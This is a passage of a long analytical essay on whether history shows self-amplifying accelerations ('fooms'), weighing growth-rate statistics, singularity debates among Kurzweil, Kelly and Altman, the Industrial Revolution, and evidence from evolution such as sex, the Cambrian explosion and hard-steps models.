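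De Lisle and Svensson think that falling rates are nearly inevitable whatever the cause. They found them even in records of change within a single generation, mostly in harvested fish, where evolution between generations can't be the cause. Across six data sets, they report that the spread of time intervals alone explains 99.5% of the differences in how rate and time vary together. With so few data points, and a drop to 39% when the body-size data are removed, this figure is less convincing than their algebra.

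If b is above 1, however, longer intervals give higher rates. Darwins measure change in the logarithm of size, so exponential growth counts as a steady trend and only superexponential growth would have this effect. De Lisle and Svensson name several self-reinforcing processes that might produce accelerating change, such as runaway sexual selection, in which an exaggerated trait and the preference for it drive each other. They suspect that these processes soon reach an equilibrium and are unlikely to continue unchecked for millennia. This is an informed guess, not based on a survey, and they leave open how common such processes are.

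### Comparing equal stretches of time

As a remedy, O'Meara and Beaulieu recommend comparing intervals of equal length. Tree-ring researchers often do this already. Contrary to expectation, a study of recent bird extinctions that used a moving 100-year window did not find the highest rate at the present.

The reply's timeline fails this standard because it compares a century of technology with millions of years of evolution. Another claim in the same thread, that more has happened in the last couple of centuries than in the previous couple of eons, has the same problem. Both claims may be true, but testing them properly would require knowing what happened in a typical century of the deep past, and fossils can seldom be dated that precisely. For most of the history of life, a contrast between a busy recent century and a quiet average over 100 million years is not evidence that evolution accelerated.

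Hanson's comparison of foraging with farming holds up better. Foraging lasted two million years, about 310 times as long as the farming era, and by his figures it had 8.7 doublings. That averages about 0.03 doublings per stretch as long as the farming era, which had 7.5. An error of a factor of two in the number of early foragers would change the foraging total by only one doubling. Some of the 310 stretches surely saw much faster growth than the average and others saw decline, but the gains and losses must add up to 8.7, so a typical stretch can't have come close to the farming rate. But the averages would not show a group of foragers that multiplied as fast as farmers for a thousand years and then died out.

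## Would people living through a foom notice it?

A forager in a group that multiplied as fast as farmers would probably not have known that anything unusual was happening. The commenter who counted biology, brains and farming as fooms extended this to fooms in general, saying they have a "relativistic element", so that history can run millions of times faster than before without feeling special to anyone in it. If that is right, life seeming ordinary is no reason to deny that a foom has happened or is happening now.

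"Relativistic" could mean at least three things here. It could describe the growth curve, since an exponential looks the same from every point on it. It could describe people, who judge change by what happens in their own lifetimes. Or it could describe minds that speed up with everything around them, so that a year with a hundred times as much change also contains a hundred times as many thoughts.

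### How far the comparison with physics holds

No experiment in a closed cabin can detect steady motion, so coffee pours in a smoothly flying aircraft just as it does at home. But every passenger feels the aircraft accelerate on the runway.

Growth behaves similarly if we plot the logarithm of x. Exponential growth rises by the same amount every year, like a vehicle at constant speed, while superexponential growth rises by more each year, like a vehicle that accelerates. The comparison therefore supports the commenter only while the growth rate is constant. When the rate rises, people living through it can in principle notice. In the earlier example with a = 2, x grows at 2% a year in year 50, 10% in year 90 and 100% in year 99, and anyone who kept accounts would see the difference.

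Minds that speed up are a special case, and some mathematics supports the commenter's rule for them. Suppose a mind runs at a speed proportional to x, and let τ be time as that mind experiences it, so that dτ = x·dt. If dx/dt = k·x², then dividing by x gives dx/dτ = k·x, which is ordinary exponential growth. With k = 0.01, the mind experiences every doubling as lasting about 69 years, however little calendar time it takes. By year 99 it has lived through about 460 years of its own time. It could still notice the foom by observing the outside world, because it now runs a hundred times as fast as at the start and a single day seems to last more than three months.

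The futurist Ray Kurzweil had a similar contrast in mind in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In the first chapter, which is on The Kurzweil Library's website, he predicts growth so steep that it will appear to rupture human history from the viewpoint of "unenhanced biological humanity". People who had merged with the machines would presumably see less of a break. Such a difference can't explain why anyone in the past missed a foom, because there is no sign that farmers thought faster than foragers, and the origin of life had no witnesses.

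### What one lifetime can show

The claim about lifetimes is easy to check. If the economy doubles every D years, it grows by a factor of 2^(60/D) over a sixty-year life. The table uses the rounded doubling times from *The Growth Groove Game*.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Growth over 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | 0.017% |
| Farming | 1,000 years | 4.2% |
| Industry | 15 years | 16-fold |

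At the foraging rate, a population of 6,000 would gain one person in sixty years. A farming village of 500 would gain about 21, which one epidemic or bad harvest could easily hide. In an industrial economy, the increase would be 16-fold, and people would notice it without statistics. The commenter is therefore right about ordinary life as a forager or farmer, but wrong about life in an industrial economy.

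Foragers noticed no growth because hardly any took place in a lifetime. Skeptics refuse to call it a foom for the same reason, so the example gives only limited support to believers in past fooms. A fast foom would be hard to miss. If the economy doubled every month, as in Hanson's forecast, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

People are worse at judging whether change is speeding up. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued that he had seen less technological progress than his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw electric light, cars, airplanes, nuclear power and antibiotics arrive, and over those years child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80%. Nordmann, born in 1956, had mainly seen computers develop.

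However, Nordmann was comparing about eighty years with fifty-two. If output had doubled every fifteen years throughout, it would have grown 40-fold in her lifetime and only 11-fold in his, with no slowdown. One reader of the article shared Nordmann's impression at first, but changed his mind while listing everything that had become common since about 1957, including pocket calculators, credit cards, heart pacemakers and satellites.

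### Is the singularity always near?

In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium in 2006, the writer Kevin Kelly based a wider argument on the shape of the curve. On an ordinary graph of exponential growth, the line looks almost vertical at the end, wherever the graph ends. Kelly imagined Benjamin Franklin (who had actually died in 1790) drawing such a graph in 1800 and concluding that progress was about to shoot up to infinity. If a quantity doubles every fifteen years, its level sixty years ago is always a sixteenth of today's, whether "today" is in 1900 or 2000, so the graph has the same shape once it is scaled to fit the page.

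This is correct for exponential growth, but growth has not always been exponential. In a Hacker News discussion of *The Singularity Is Always Near*, the commenter DavidSJ objected that economic history is superexponential, or has at least jumped separately at the transitions to agriculture and industry. Kelly's argument applies within one of Hanson's growth modes, but not to someone living through a change between modes.

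Kurzweil (2006) gave a different answer in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, though he agreed that exponential growth is smooth and that the singularity is not a discrete event. His example was the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. When it grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Its growth from 10 million to 80 million ten years later changed the world, even though the two stretches look identical on a logarithmic graph.

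Kurzweil's example shows why the symmetry of the curve matters less than Kelly thought. The network grew a thousandfold while the number of people it could affect hardly changed. Similarly, if an AI system does a thousandth of a researcher's work, one more doubling makes little difference, but after ten doublings it matches the researcher. A point on the curve is special only if the curve passes something there that isn't growing with it.

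Kelly also argued, without relying on graphs, that people can recognize a transition to a new level only after they have reached it. He retold a friend's story about cavemen around a campfire 100,000 years ago, one of whom announces that they are all talking. The others have no idea what he means. In Kelly's view, language and writing came so gradually that the people who acquired them saw no break, and he expected the next hundred years to seem just as ordinary. This is plausible for language, but the story isn't evidence, and Kelly offers none that people would also fail to notice a change that takes ten years.

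Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar prediction in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. He said that the takeoff had started and that humanity was "past the event horizon", but that the world was much less weird than one might expect. "From a relativistic perspective," he wrote, "the singularity happens bit by bit". He argued that the curve of progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, and that living through it will probably feel impressive but manageable. His main reason was that people get used to things. They are amazed that an AI can write a beautiful paragraph, and soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel.

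An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return. Kurzweil preferred this comparison to one with a point of infinite growth, because a horizon is only hard to see past. It also fits Altman's claim better than the comparison with steady motion, because according to general relativity, someone who falls into a large enough black hole feels nothing special at the horizon, even though they can no longer turn back. The comparison proves little about AI, since nobody has shown that AI progress has such a boundary.

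Fortune (2025) took the word "gentle" to put Altman in the slow, or at least "slowish", takeoff camp, but a fast takeoff could also feel gentle if people adapt quickly enough. Altman wrote that if AI could do a decade's worth of research in a year or a month, the rate of progress would be very different. This fits badly with his reassurance about one smooth curve, because a change of rate is what people can detect.

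The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, accepted for the sake of argument that the takeoff had begun and called the present the "calm before the storm". He argued that building superintelligence is what makes the world weird, and that being close to building it changes little. He also doubted that people had got used to AI. He thought they were too busy to find out what it could do, and that even he had not found time to explore the latest models properly. His most serious objection was that people can't adapt to some changes, such as something that kills them or outcompetes them for what they need to live. How such changes feel to the people living through them is irrelevant, because what matters is whether they can still respond.

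An article from the University of Sydney rejected Altman's claim by looking at how the systems work. AI models help improve some of their own components, for example by generating training data, but they don't edit their own weights as they run, and people start every round of training or engineering. Altman had already conceded part of this when he called the present situation a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. A process can amplify itself with people in the loop, so the objection doesn't rule out that a takeoff has begun. But it rests on something others can check, unlike an impression of how weird the world feels.

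### Did anyone notice the Industrial Revolution?

The historian E. A. Wrigley, in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010), calls the Industrial Revolution "curiously and instructively imperceptible to contemporaries". Wrigley writes that an ordinary Englishman of the 1790s knew France was having a revolution, but would have been astonished to learn that he was living through a more important one. The leading economists, Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, all ruled out the kind of lasting growth that followed.

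They had good reasons. Production needed labor, capital and land, and the supply of land was fixed. More cloth required more pasture for sheep, and more iron required more wood for charcoal. As output grew, people had to farm poorer land or work the existing land harder, so returns fell until growth stopped. Coal removed this limit by supplying heat and, through the steam engine, mechanical power without taking up farmland. The economists' theory gave them no reason to look for this change, although it was happening around them. According to Wrigley's figures in VoxEU, coal already supplied half of the energy used in England and Wales in the first decade of the 1700s and nearly four fifths a century later.

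Riello and O'Brien (2004), in *Reconstructing the Industrial Revolution*, also list many writers who seemed equally unaware, including Jane Austen, Wordsworth and Byron. Industry was concentrated in a few regions, while most of the elite lived in the countryside and spent the season in London or Bath. The government had figures for exports and imports, but it did not count the population until the first census in 1801. Before then, a significant minority of educated people thought the population was stagnant or shrinking. Riello and O'Brien read about ninety travel diaries and similar accounts, and found that foreign visitors were more aware than the British that a new type of economy was emerging. The visitors could compare Britain with their own countries.

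But some people in Britain did notice the Industrial Revolution as it happened. Hardy (2016), in *The Origins of the Idea of the Industrial Revolution*, quotes the journalist William Combe, who wrote in 1789 that Richard Arkwright's spinning machine had foreshadowed "a considerable revolution in the manufactures of Great Britain". In 1814 Patrick Colquhoun, who had studied the cotton industry since the 1780s, found the progress of the previous thirty years beyond belief. The prime minister, Lord Liverpool, told Parliament in 1822 that anyone who had been away since 1792 would find "the whole face of the country entirely altered".

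These men were mostly looking at cotton and steam, and Hardy warns that this made the transformation seem more sudden and more national than it was. An industry can grow very fast while it is still too small to affect the total, so the change was most visible to the people closest to cotton. Many also feared that the boom was a product of the wars with France and would not last, and the downturns after 1815 seemed to prove them right. The idea of a lasting transformation took hold only after the recovery of the early 1820s, more than thirty years after Combe's remark.

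People living through the Industrial Revolution could see rapid change, but they took a generation to recognize that the faster pace was permanent. Historians still disagree about when the revolution began. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who did much to spread the idea of a technological singularity, suggested in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* that if an AI takeoff lasted years, people might still be debating exactly where it began and ended.

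### Why milestones crowd toward the present

People who look back over the whole of history are liable to make the opposite mistake and see acceleration where there may be none. *The Singularity Is Near* contains a chart called "Countdown to Singularity", which plots major events in biology and technology. The horizontal axis shows how many years before the present each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic. The events fall close to a straight line, and the gaps between them shrink from a vast stretch of prehistory to a few decades.

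A very simple list produces such a line. Suppose it has five events, which happened 1,000,000, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 years ago. The gaps between them are 900,000, 90,000, 9,000 and 900 years. Each gap is 90% of the age of the event before it, so

log(gap) = log(age) + log(0.9)

which is a straight line with a slope of 1. Any list with about the same number of entries for every tenfold stretch of time will give roughly this result.

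Now suppose that equally important events happened once a century for a million years. A complete list would have 10,000 entries, all 100 years apart, and the line would be flat. But nobody prints a list that long. If the compiler keeps only the five events above, the chart shows the same steep line as before. We can't tell from the chart whether events really came faster or whether the compiler left out more of the old ones.

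In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), Kevin Drum pointed out that Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before the present. He extended the line to the previous month and found that world-changing inventions should now be arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend such a line, because a logarithmic axis of years before the present cannot show the future. He said the chart was meant only to show past acceleration, and that he used graphs with an ordinary time axis for forecasts.

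Kurzweil was right about the extension. If every gap is a fixed fraction of an event's age, the gaps must shrink to nothing at the present, whatever year the chart is made. But his defense doesn't address the larger problem, which is that omitting more of the older events can also produce the apparent acceleration in the past.

Kurzweil's data included lists from many sources, but even lists that agree can share a bias if their authors all live at the same time. Theodore Modis, the physicist who had collected the lists, became one of Kurzweil's critics. In *The Singularity Myth*, he accuses Kurzweil and his followers of failing to verify their data carefully or estimate the uncertainties.

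The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber raised this objection to his own list of milestones in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006). The milestones ran from the spread of modern humans out of Africa to the personal computer, with each interval half as long as the one before, and they converged on about 2040. He warned readers not to trust the list too much. He was born in 1963 and wanted to see the convergence, so he might have picked the patterns that suited him.

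Schmidhuber also showed how a historian in 1525 could have found the same kind of pattern. Printing with movable type reached Europe around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that. If the intervals keep halving, they add up to 96 years, so history converges in 1540. Schmidhuber suggested that people and history books may give equal space to the last lifetime, the two before it, the four before those, and so on. Important events would then seem to speed up toward the present in every age, which might explain why there have always been plenty of prophets who think the end is near.

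History may still have accelerated. Hanson's estimates of population and output are better evidence that it has, because they don't depend on which inventions people remember, even though the early figures are very uncertain.

### What an ordinary life is evidence of

The feeling that life is ordinary is weak evidence against being in a slow foom, but strong evidence against being in a very fast one. Someone might put the chance of being in a slow foom at 20%, and think life would feel ordinary with a probability of 80% during one and 95% otherwise. If life does feel ordinary, their estimate should fall to about 17%. In a foom where the economy doubles every month, life would hardly ever feel ordinary. If the chance of it feeling ordinary is 5% rather than 80%, the same 20% estimate falls to about 1%.

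Life feeling ordinary is not evidence for a foom. It would be evidence only if life felt ordinary more often during a foom than outside one, and neither Kelly nor Altman gives any reason to think so. At most, they explain why a foom might go unnoticed. We also can't infer much about what is coming from how ordinary life feels, because even superexponential growth can be slow for most of its course.

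## Did life before brains speed up its own evolution?

Evidence about the period before brains has to come from rocks, genes and laboratory experiments. Yudkowsky placed the sharpest break in the history of the universe in this period. In his November 2008 post "The First World Takeover", he wrote that nothing much happened for nine billion years after the Big Bang, until the first replicator appeared. Hanson replied that he disagreed with nothing important in this story, though he thought it more likely than not that life began before the Earth existed, which would shorten the uneventful period.

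### The first cumulative search

Before replicators, the chance of finding something depended on how easily it formed by accident and how long it lasted. Yudkowsky measured improbability in bits, each of which halves the probability. A 40-bit pattern turns up about once in a trillion random samples, since 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion. He did not expect to find a 1,000-bit pattern anywhere in the universe, because 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has 302 digits.

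Stars made planets more likely, and planets had pools where the ingredients of life could form, but these steps never formed a feedback loop. Yudkowsky considered two ways such a loop might have started. A short strand of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, could have formed by accident and copied itself. Or a set of chemicals could have formed in which each helped the next to form and the last helped the first. Either way, copying errors could then start a search that built on its own successes. The number of copies only measured how well each pattern replicated, so a device that could calculate this without making any copies would have searched just as well.

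He argued that nobody could have predicted the rise of life by extending earlier trends. With no knowledge of biology, he said, he might himself have expected the replicator to fill its pool and stop. In a later comment he called the rise of life "Life Go FOOM".

The first replicator was certainly self-amplifying, because copies made more copies, but its speed is harder to judge. We can't measure it on the growth clock, because there had been no cumulative improvement before and zero has no doubling time. On the calendar clock, the start may have been quick. In 2024 a team led by Edmund Moody used genetic differences among living organisms to estimate that their last common ancestor lived about 4.2 billion years ago, some 300 million years after the Earth formed. The team also estimated that this ancestor was already a cell with around 2,600 proteins. If these estimates are right and life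 began on Earth, evolution produced something like a modern bacterium in a few hundred million years. The first clear fossils of complex cells date from about 2.5 billion years later. These dates give no sign that evolution accelerated, but without an accepted scale of complexity, we can't say that it slowed down either.

### What selection builds and how it works

To explain why evolution might speed up, Yudkowsky separated the object level from the meta level. The object level is what a process improves, such as cats, and the meta level is the process itself. For most of life's history, that process has been mutation, reproduction and selection. A cat is far more complicated than the process, as one would expect after billions of years of selection.

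Most of the feedback in evolution happens at the object level, where a new adaptation makes other adaptations useful or possible. Nerves, for example, let one end of an animal communicate with the other, which may have made large, moving bodies possible. But a species with nerves evolves by the same process as one without them. Yudkowsky compared evolution to a search that jumps from island to island. Good islands tend to lie near better ones, so the search keeps finding better islands without getting better at jumping.

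Occasionally, a change does reach the meta level. Yudkowsky named three examples:

- Cells tied together the fates of the genes inside them. A gene that made something useful no longer gave it away to every competitor drifting nearby.
- DNA separated the storage of information from the chemical work of the cell. It also copied information more accurately, so a genome could hold more before errors ruined it.
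- Sex combined genes from two parents, which added a new step to the process of selection.

Yudkowsky thought a good programmer would come up with such ideas in the first ten minutes. Evolution rarely arrives at them, because a change that would speed up adaptation over the next thousand generations dies out unless it also benefits its carriers within the next two or so. For the same reason, he rejected "it speeds up evolution" as an explanation of how sex began.

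The growth equation dx/dt = k·x^a helps separate the two kinds of feedback. Let x be the stock of useful adaptations. If each adaptation creates openings for others, a is above 0, and Yudkowsky accepted that this alone could produce exponential growth. A change at the meta level raises k. If cells, DNA and sex each doubled k, evolution would be eight times as fast, but these increases would be spread over billions of years. Full recursion would require k to keep rising with x, so that every improvement sped up the search for the next. On Yudkowsky's account, evolution never reached this point, and he expected full recursion only from an AI that could redesign itself completely.

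Yudkowsky also considered the feedback that snewman had in mind, in which a fitter species grows more numerous and so has more mutations to select from. He guessed, without working out the mathematics, that the speed of evolution rises with the logarithm of population size until the population is large enough for every nearby mutation to occur. If so, this feedback is weak, because a population would have to grow from a million to a trillion to evolve twice as fast.

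### Hanson's fossil test

Hanson used the theory to predict that, if the meta level matters most, the largest jumps in growth should come from a new process, such as natural selection or human culture, and the next largest from improvements to the process, such as cells and sex. Everything else should matter less. He compared this ranking with five dramatic events in the fossil record, and Yudkowsky later gave his own reading of each event.

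| Event | Hanson's date (billion years ago) | Yudkowsky's reading |
|---|---|---|
| First cells | 3.8 | mostly opened up new designs, but should count as meta-level if sex does |
| Thread-like bacteria | 3.5 | unimportant |
| Single-celled eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | 1.8 | unimportant |
| Sexual eukaryotes | 1.1 | the clearest meta-level change |
| Animals | 0.6 | a huge object-level change |

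Hanson judged that perhaps two of the five improved the process of evolution and that none introduced a new process. He conceded that the fossil record is too poor for a close match, but he found no strong support for the ranking.

Yudkowsky expected sex to let genomes hold more information and to help new adaptations replace old ones faster. Fossils don't record either effect directly. He couldn't say whether sex should lead to more species. Faster adaptation might split populations more often, but interbreeding mixes their genes and holds them together. He denied ever claiming that object-level changes must be small, since some open up enormous numbers of new designs. He also admitted that his categories were starting to break down, because DNA opened up so many designs that perhaps any change on that scale should count as meta-level.

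Hanson asked why anyone should expect a future meta-level change to cause a speedup if past speedups weren't clearly connected to such changes. By the end of the exchange, he agreed that meta-level innovations may well be bigger on average, but insisted that other factors also matter, such as how many new designs an innovation opens up.

Newer evidence makes Hanson's test less informative. Cells and DNA probably both came before the last common ancestor of all life, and hardly any rock survives from that time. Sex may also be much older than his list suggests. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) treat sex as part of the origin of eukaryotes, because the last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes already reproduced sexually. If so, the clearest meta-level change was part of an event that Yudkowsky had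 dismissed.

The effects of sex may have taken a very long time to appear. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) dates early eukaryote fossils to about 1.7 billion years ago and the split between animals, fungi and other complex multicellular groups to about 800 million years ago. If the organisms in those early fossils already reproduced sexually, about 900 million years passed before complex multicellular life began to diversify.

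### Does sex speed up adaptation?

Biologists can test the effect of sex on evolution experimentally, because some organisms can reproduce with or without it. In one experiment with baker's yeast, six populations had sex every 90 generations, while twelve others reproduced only by cloning. After about 1,000 generations, including 11 rounds of sex, the sexual populations had adapted significantly faster.

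DNA sequencing showed why. In a population of clones, a useful mutation spreads only together with the other mutations in its lineage. If two useful mutations arise in different lineages, the lineages compete and one mutation is usually lost. Harmful mutations can also spread through the whole population if they happen to share a lineage with a useful one, and in the experiment some did. Sex separates useful mutations from the others in their lineage. Fewer mutations took over the sexual populations, but nearly all of those that did changed a protein, and the researchers found no harmful ones among them. Among mutations that became common enough to detect in the clones, those that changed a protein were about as likely to take over as those that didn't.

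Experiments on other populations give similar results. *Sex initiates adaptive evolution by recombination between beneficial loci* finds that in small aquatic animals, sex helps at the very start of adaptation by combining useful variants of different genes. *Embracing Complexity*, a review of yeast experiments, concludes that sex also helps populations adapt from variation they already have. But *Does Sex Speed Up Evolutionary Rate and Increase Biodiversity?* (Melián, Alonso and colleagues, 2012) notes some evidence that sex slows evolution. Finding a mate takes effort and exposes animals to predators and disease, and sex can remove major genetic rearrangements.

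Yudkowsky was therefore probably right that sex speeds up adaptation. These experiments are evidence for a higher k in the growth equation, but they don't show a compounding gain, in which sexual populations keep getting better at evolving.

### How fast was the Cambrian explosion?

The best-known burst in the fossil record began near the start of the Cambrian period, about 539 million years ago. Most animal phyla, the major groups with distinct body plans, appear in the record within a few tens of millions of years. Some of these animals had brains, but the changes affected every part of their bodies.

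Biologists can estimate how fast such groups evolved by comparing the anatomy and DNA of their living descendants. They place the differences on a dated family tree and estimate how much change happened on each branch. *Rates of phenotypic and genomic evolution during the Cambrian explosion* (Lee, Soubrier and Edgecombe, 2013) did this for arthropods, the phylum that includes insects, spiders and crustaceans. It found that anatomy evolved about 4 times as fast during the explosion as afterward, and DNA about 5.5 times as fast. The estimates are similar whether arthropods began to diversify 542 or 650 million years ago. Both rates are within the range that natural selection can produce in living organisms.

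The burst was short by geological standards. Paterson, Edgecombe and Lee (2019) found in *Trilobite evolutionary rates constrain the duration of the Cambrian explosion* that trilobites, extinct arthropods with hard shells, evolved at a constant rate throughout their Cambrian fossil record. Because that record begins about 521 million years ago, Paterson and colleagues concluded that the explosion was largely over by then, after some 20 million years.

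Guo, Roper-Smith and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to 16 phyla in *Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution*, using 203 genes and 2,232 features of anatomy and development. They found that most of the acceleration came earlier, in the Ediacaran period, which lasted from about 635 to 539 million years ago. Genes changed fastest in the middle of the Ediacaran, and bodies changed fastest around the time it ended and the Cambrian began. In their view, there was no specifically Cambrian explosion in the rate of evolution. The explosions in ecology and in the number of species came later and built on what had already evolved.

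Evolution sped up first in traits involved in embryonic development, then in those involved in feeding and movement. We would expect this order if one innovation opened the way to the next. But the rates of genetic and bodily change were barely related, with one statistically explaining only 7% of the variation in the other. An outside cause, such as more oxygen in the sea, could also have sped up evolution without life amplifying its own progress.

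Guo and colleagues estimate that rates of evolution generally peaked at roughly ten times the background level, but reached about 90 times the average on the branch that led to arthropods. A tenfold increase that lasted 20 million years would have produced as much change as 200 million years at the background rate. That is a large effect, but by Hanson's figures the shift from foraging to farming raised the growth rate about 270-fold. The Cambrian explosion was a real speedup on the growth clock, though it was extremely slow in calendar time.

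### Why did the burst end?

One common explanation is that animals filled the available niches. The first large burrowers and predators had few competitors, while later ones had to displace animals that were already well adapted. On this account, the feedback ran out because each new species left less room for others. Another explanation, held by some biologists, is that the gene networks that lay out an embryo's basic body plan, which they call "kernels", became so interconnected that almost any change was fatal. Evolution could then still alter legs and jaws but could no longer produce new phyla.

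*At the Origin of Animals* raises a problem for the second explanation. The common ancestor of several phyla can't have had a kernel that prevented new body plans, since its descendants evolved several. Each phylum's ancestors must therefore have become rigid separately, and it is hard to see why this happened in the lineages that led to living phyla but not in their extinct relatives.

Hindsight may also make the burst look bigger than it was. Yudkowsky recalled a dispute in which one biologist wondered why evolution was no longer as creative as it had been in the Cambrian. Another replied that Cambrian animals weren't very different from one another, and that their differences seem important only because their descendants became today's major groups.

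Budd and Mann's *Survival and selection biases in early animal evolution* (2020) gives a statistical version of this argument. In one of its simulations, each species has a constant chance of splitting in two (0.544 per million years) and a slightly lower chance of dying out (0.5). A group that starts with one species has only an 8% chance of surviving indefinitely, because 1 − 0.5/0.544 ≈ 0.08. If it reaches ten species, its chance rises to 57%. The groups that survive are therefore mostly those that happened to grow quickly at first, so their histories show an early burst followed by a slowdown, even though each species' chances of splitting and dying out stayed constant.

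This bias gets worse if researchers choose an unusually large group, and arthropods are the largest phylum. Holmes and Budd (2022) suggest in *Reassessing a cryptic history of early trilobite evolution* that the bias may also explain the early diversification of trilobites. But it can't easily explain everything that Lee and colleagues found. Budd and Mann concede that luck in the number of species should not, by itself, make anatomy and DNA change much faster in the lineages that survived. *Ecological innovations in the Cambrian* argues that chance alone is unlikely to explain both the rapid rise and the final extinction of the trilobites.

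The slowdown in the family trees may also be due to the choice of species. Guo and colleagues chose species that would help them reconstruct the oldest branches, so about two thirds of the lineages in their data had appeared by 500 million years ago, compared with about 5% by 600 million years ago. Later branches are long, and averaging over a long branch hides short bursts, just as averaging over any long interval does. Guo and colleagues trust the acceleration but have "no confidence" in the deceleration after about 500 to 400 million years ago.

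Fossil counts, which don't depend on a choice of living species, also show a change. According to *The evolutionary dynamics of the early Palaeozoic marine biodiversity accumulation*, marine genera appeared and died out much faster in the Cambrian than afterward, with a sharp break around the start of the next period, the Ordovician. Something about ecology probably changed, but the turnover of genera is not the same as the speed at which bodies evolve. None of the explanations has clear enough support to show that a self-amplifying process hit a limit.

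### Does diversity feed on itself?

The number of marine genera over the past half billion years offers a longer test. The paleontologist Jack Sepkoski described diversity with logistic curves, which follow the equation

dN/dt = r·N·(1 − N/K)

where N is the number of groups, r is their growth rate when there are few of them, and K is the ceiling. While N is small, growth is nearly exponential, since more groups produce more new ones. As N approaches K, growth stops. Sepkoski combined several such curves, so that one set of animals could level off while another was still expanding.

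In 2007 Alexander Markov and Andrey Korotayev argued that a superexponential curve, dN/dt = k·N², fits the record of marine diversity better than an exponential or logistic one. This is the growth equation with a = 2. They suggested that more diverse communities are more complex in structure, and that this complexity supports more diversity. If they are right, the percentage growth rate of marine diversity rose over hundreds of millions of years.

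The fit alone is weak evidence for this mechanism. Younger rocks are more abundant and better studied, so paleontologists find more genera in them even if no more were alive at the time. Correcting for this makes the rise in diversity considerably smaller. Turnover was also high in the Cambrian, and new genera appeared fastest when there were few of them. If growth per genus did increase later, it must have been because genera lasted longer, so superexponential growth in diversity would not mean that evolutionary innovation sped up.

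Budd and Mann doubt that real ecosystems have the fixed ceilings that logistic models assume, and they point out that lucky early growth in groups that became large can produce much the same curve. Diversity may at times have led to more diversity, but neither equation shows that the search for new designs was speeding up.

### Rare luck or a slow planet?

Most of the history of life consists of long waits, which skeptics cite as evidence against a foom. The physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983 that the waits were long because what followed them was improbable. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, which is within a factor of about two of the Sun's expected lifetime of 10 billion years. Carter found this similarity suspicious because biology and the Sun work by unrelated processes. If intelligent life usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should expect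 the Sun to be young. If it usually takes much longer, it appears on only a few lucky planets, usually late in their stars' lives.

Carter attributed the long expected time to a few "hard steps". His later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), defines a hard step as an essential step that is "against the odds within the allowed time". Mills and colleagues compared the steps listed in eight publications. All eight listed the origin of life and *Homo sapiens*, six listed the origin of eukaryotes, five listed photosynthesis that releases oxygen, and four listed complex animals.

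The number of steps affects when the last one is likely to happen. The chance that a single rare event has happened by time t is roughly proportional to t. For n rare events that must happen in order, it is proportional to tⁿ. Now consider only the lucky planets, where all n steps happen within the habitable lifetime T. The average time of step m on those planets is

mT/(n + 1)

With T = 10 billion years and one hard step, it should come after about 5 billion years, which is close to the actual 4.5 billion. But the Sun is slowly getting brighter, and *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* estimates that this leaves complex life perhaps less than another billion years. With T = 5.5 billion years, four hard steps fit better, because the last should come after about 4.4 billion years.

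The formula also shows why the timeline is such weak evidence about acceleration. It gives even spacing no matter how hard each step is, so evolution could have sped up a great deal without the gaps getting any shorter. Suppose the first step takes a trillion years on average and the last only 100 billion, because life has become ten times better at completing such steps. On a planet lucky enough to complete them all in 5.5 billion years, the steps would still tend to be evenly spaced.

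Mills and colleagues propose that there were no hard steps. In their view, complex cells, then animals, and finally humans each had to wait for the planet to become suitable, and each could appear once conditions allowed it. Carter had dismissed such a delay because he could think of no particular reason for one. The slow buildup of oxygen is a plausible reason. Watson notes signs of oxygen from photosynthesis as early as 2.9 billion years ago, but the gas did not build up in the atmosphere until about 2.45 billion years ago. Before then, chemicals at the Earth's surface and gases from its interior used it up.

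The strongest evidence for hard steps is that some innovations seem to have happened only once. Eyes that form images evolved perhaps 40 times, whereas only one group of bacteria, the cyanobacteria, evolved photosynthesis that releases oxygen. Plants and algae acquired it by taking such bacteria into their cells. But a trait can also look unique because every other lineage that evolved it has died out. Mills and colleagues offer a different explanation of Carter's coincidence, though they don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. They propose that humans appeared late in the Earth's habitable life because geological processes took that long to create the conditions humans need.

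Watson combines the two ideas. He treats oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the origin of eukaryotes as plausible hard steps, each followed by hundreds of millions of years in which the planet changed. If such delays took up 1.5 billion of the 5.5 billion years, for example, humans appeared 3 billion years into the remaining 4 billion, which fits three hard steps. Watson's full model gives two or three hard steps. It also predicts that telescopes may find planets with atmospheres like the early Earth's, but probably none with oxygen-rich atmospheres like ours. Finding many oxygen-rich planets with life would support Mills and colleagues.

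The long waits are therefore poor evidence that life failed to build on its own improvements. If luck caused them, the surviving timeline would look much the same whether or not evolution was speeding up. If the environment caused them, faster adaptation would hardly have shortened them, because animals that need oxygen can't evolve until there is enough of it to breathe.

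## Was the rise of brains sudden?

Whether the rise of brains was sudden depends on what "brains" means, because the word can refer to three developments that happened at very different speeds. It can mean the first animal brains, which Hanson dated to about 600 million years ago. Some of the animals that appeared around the start of the Cambrian had brains, but another half a billion years passed before any of their descendants built a rocket. The word can also mean the growth of brains in the human lineage, most of which took place in the last 3 million years. And people often use it loosely for cumulative culture, in which each generation builds on what earlier ones knew.

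### Animal brains

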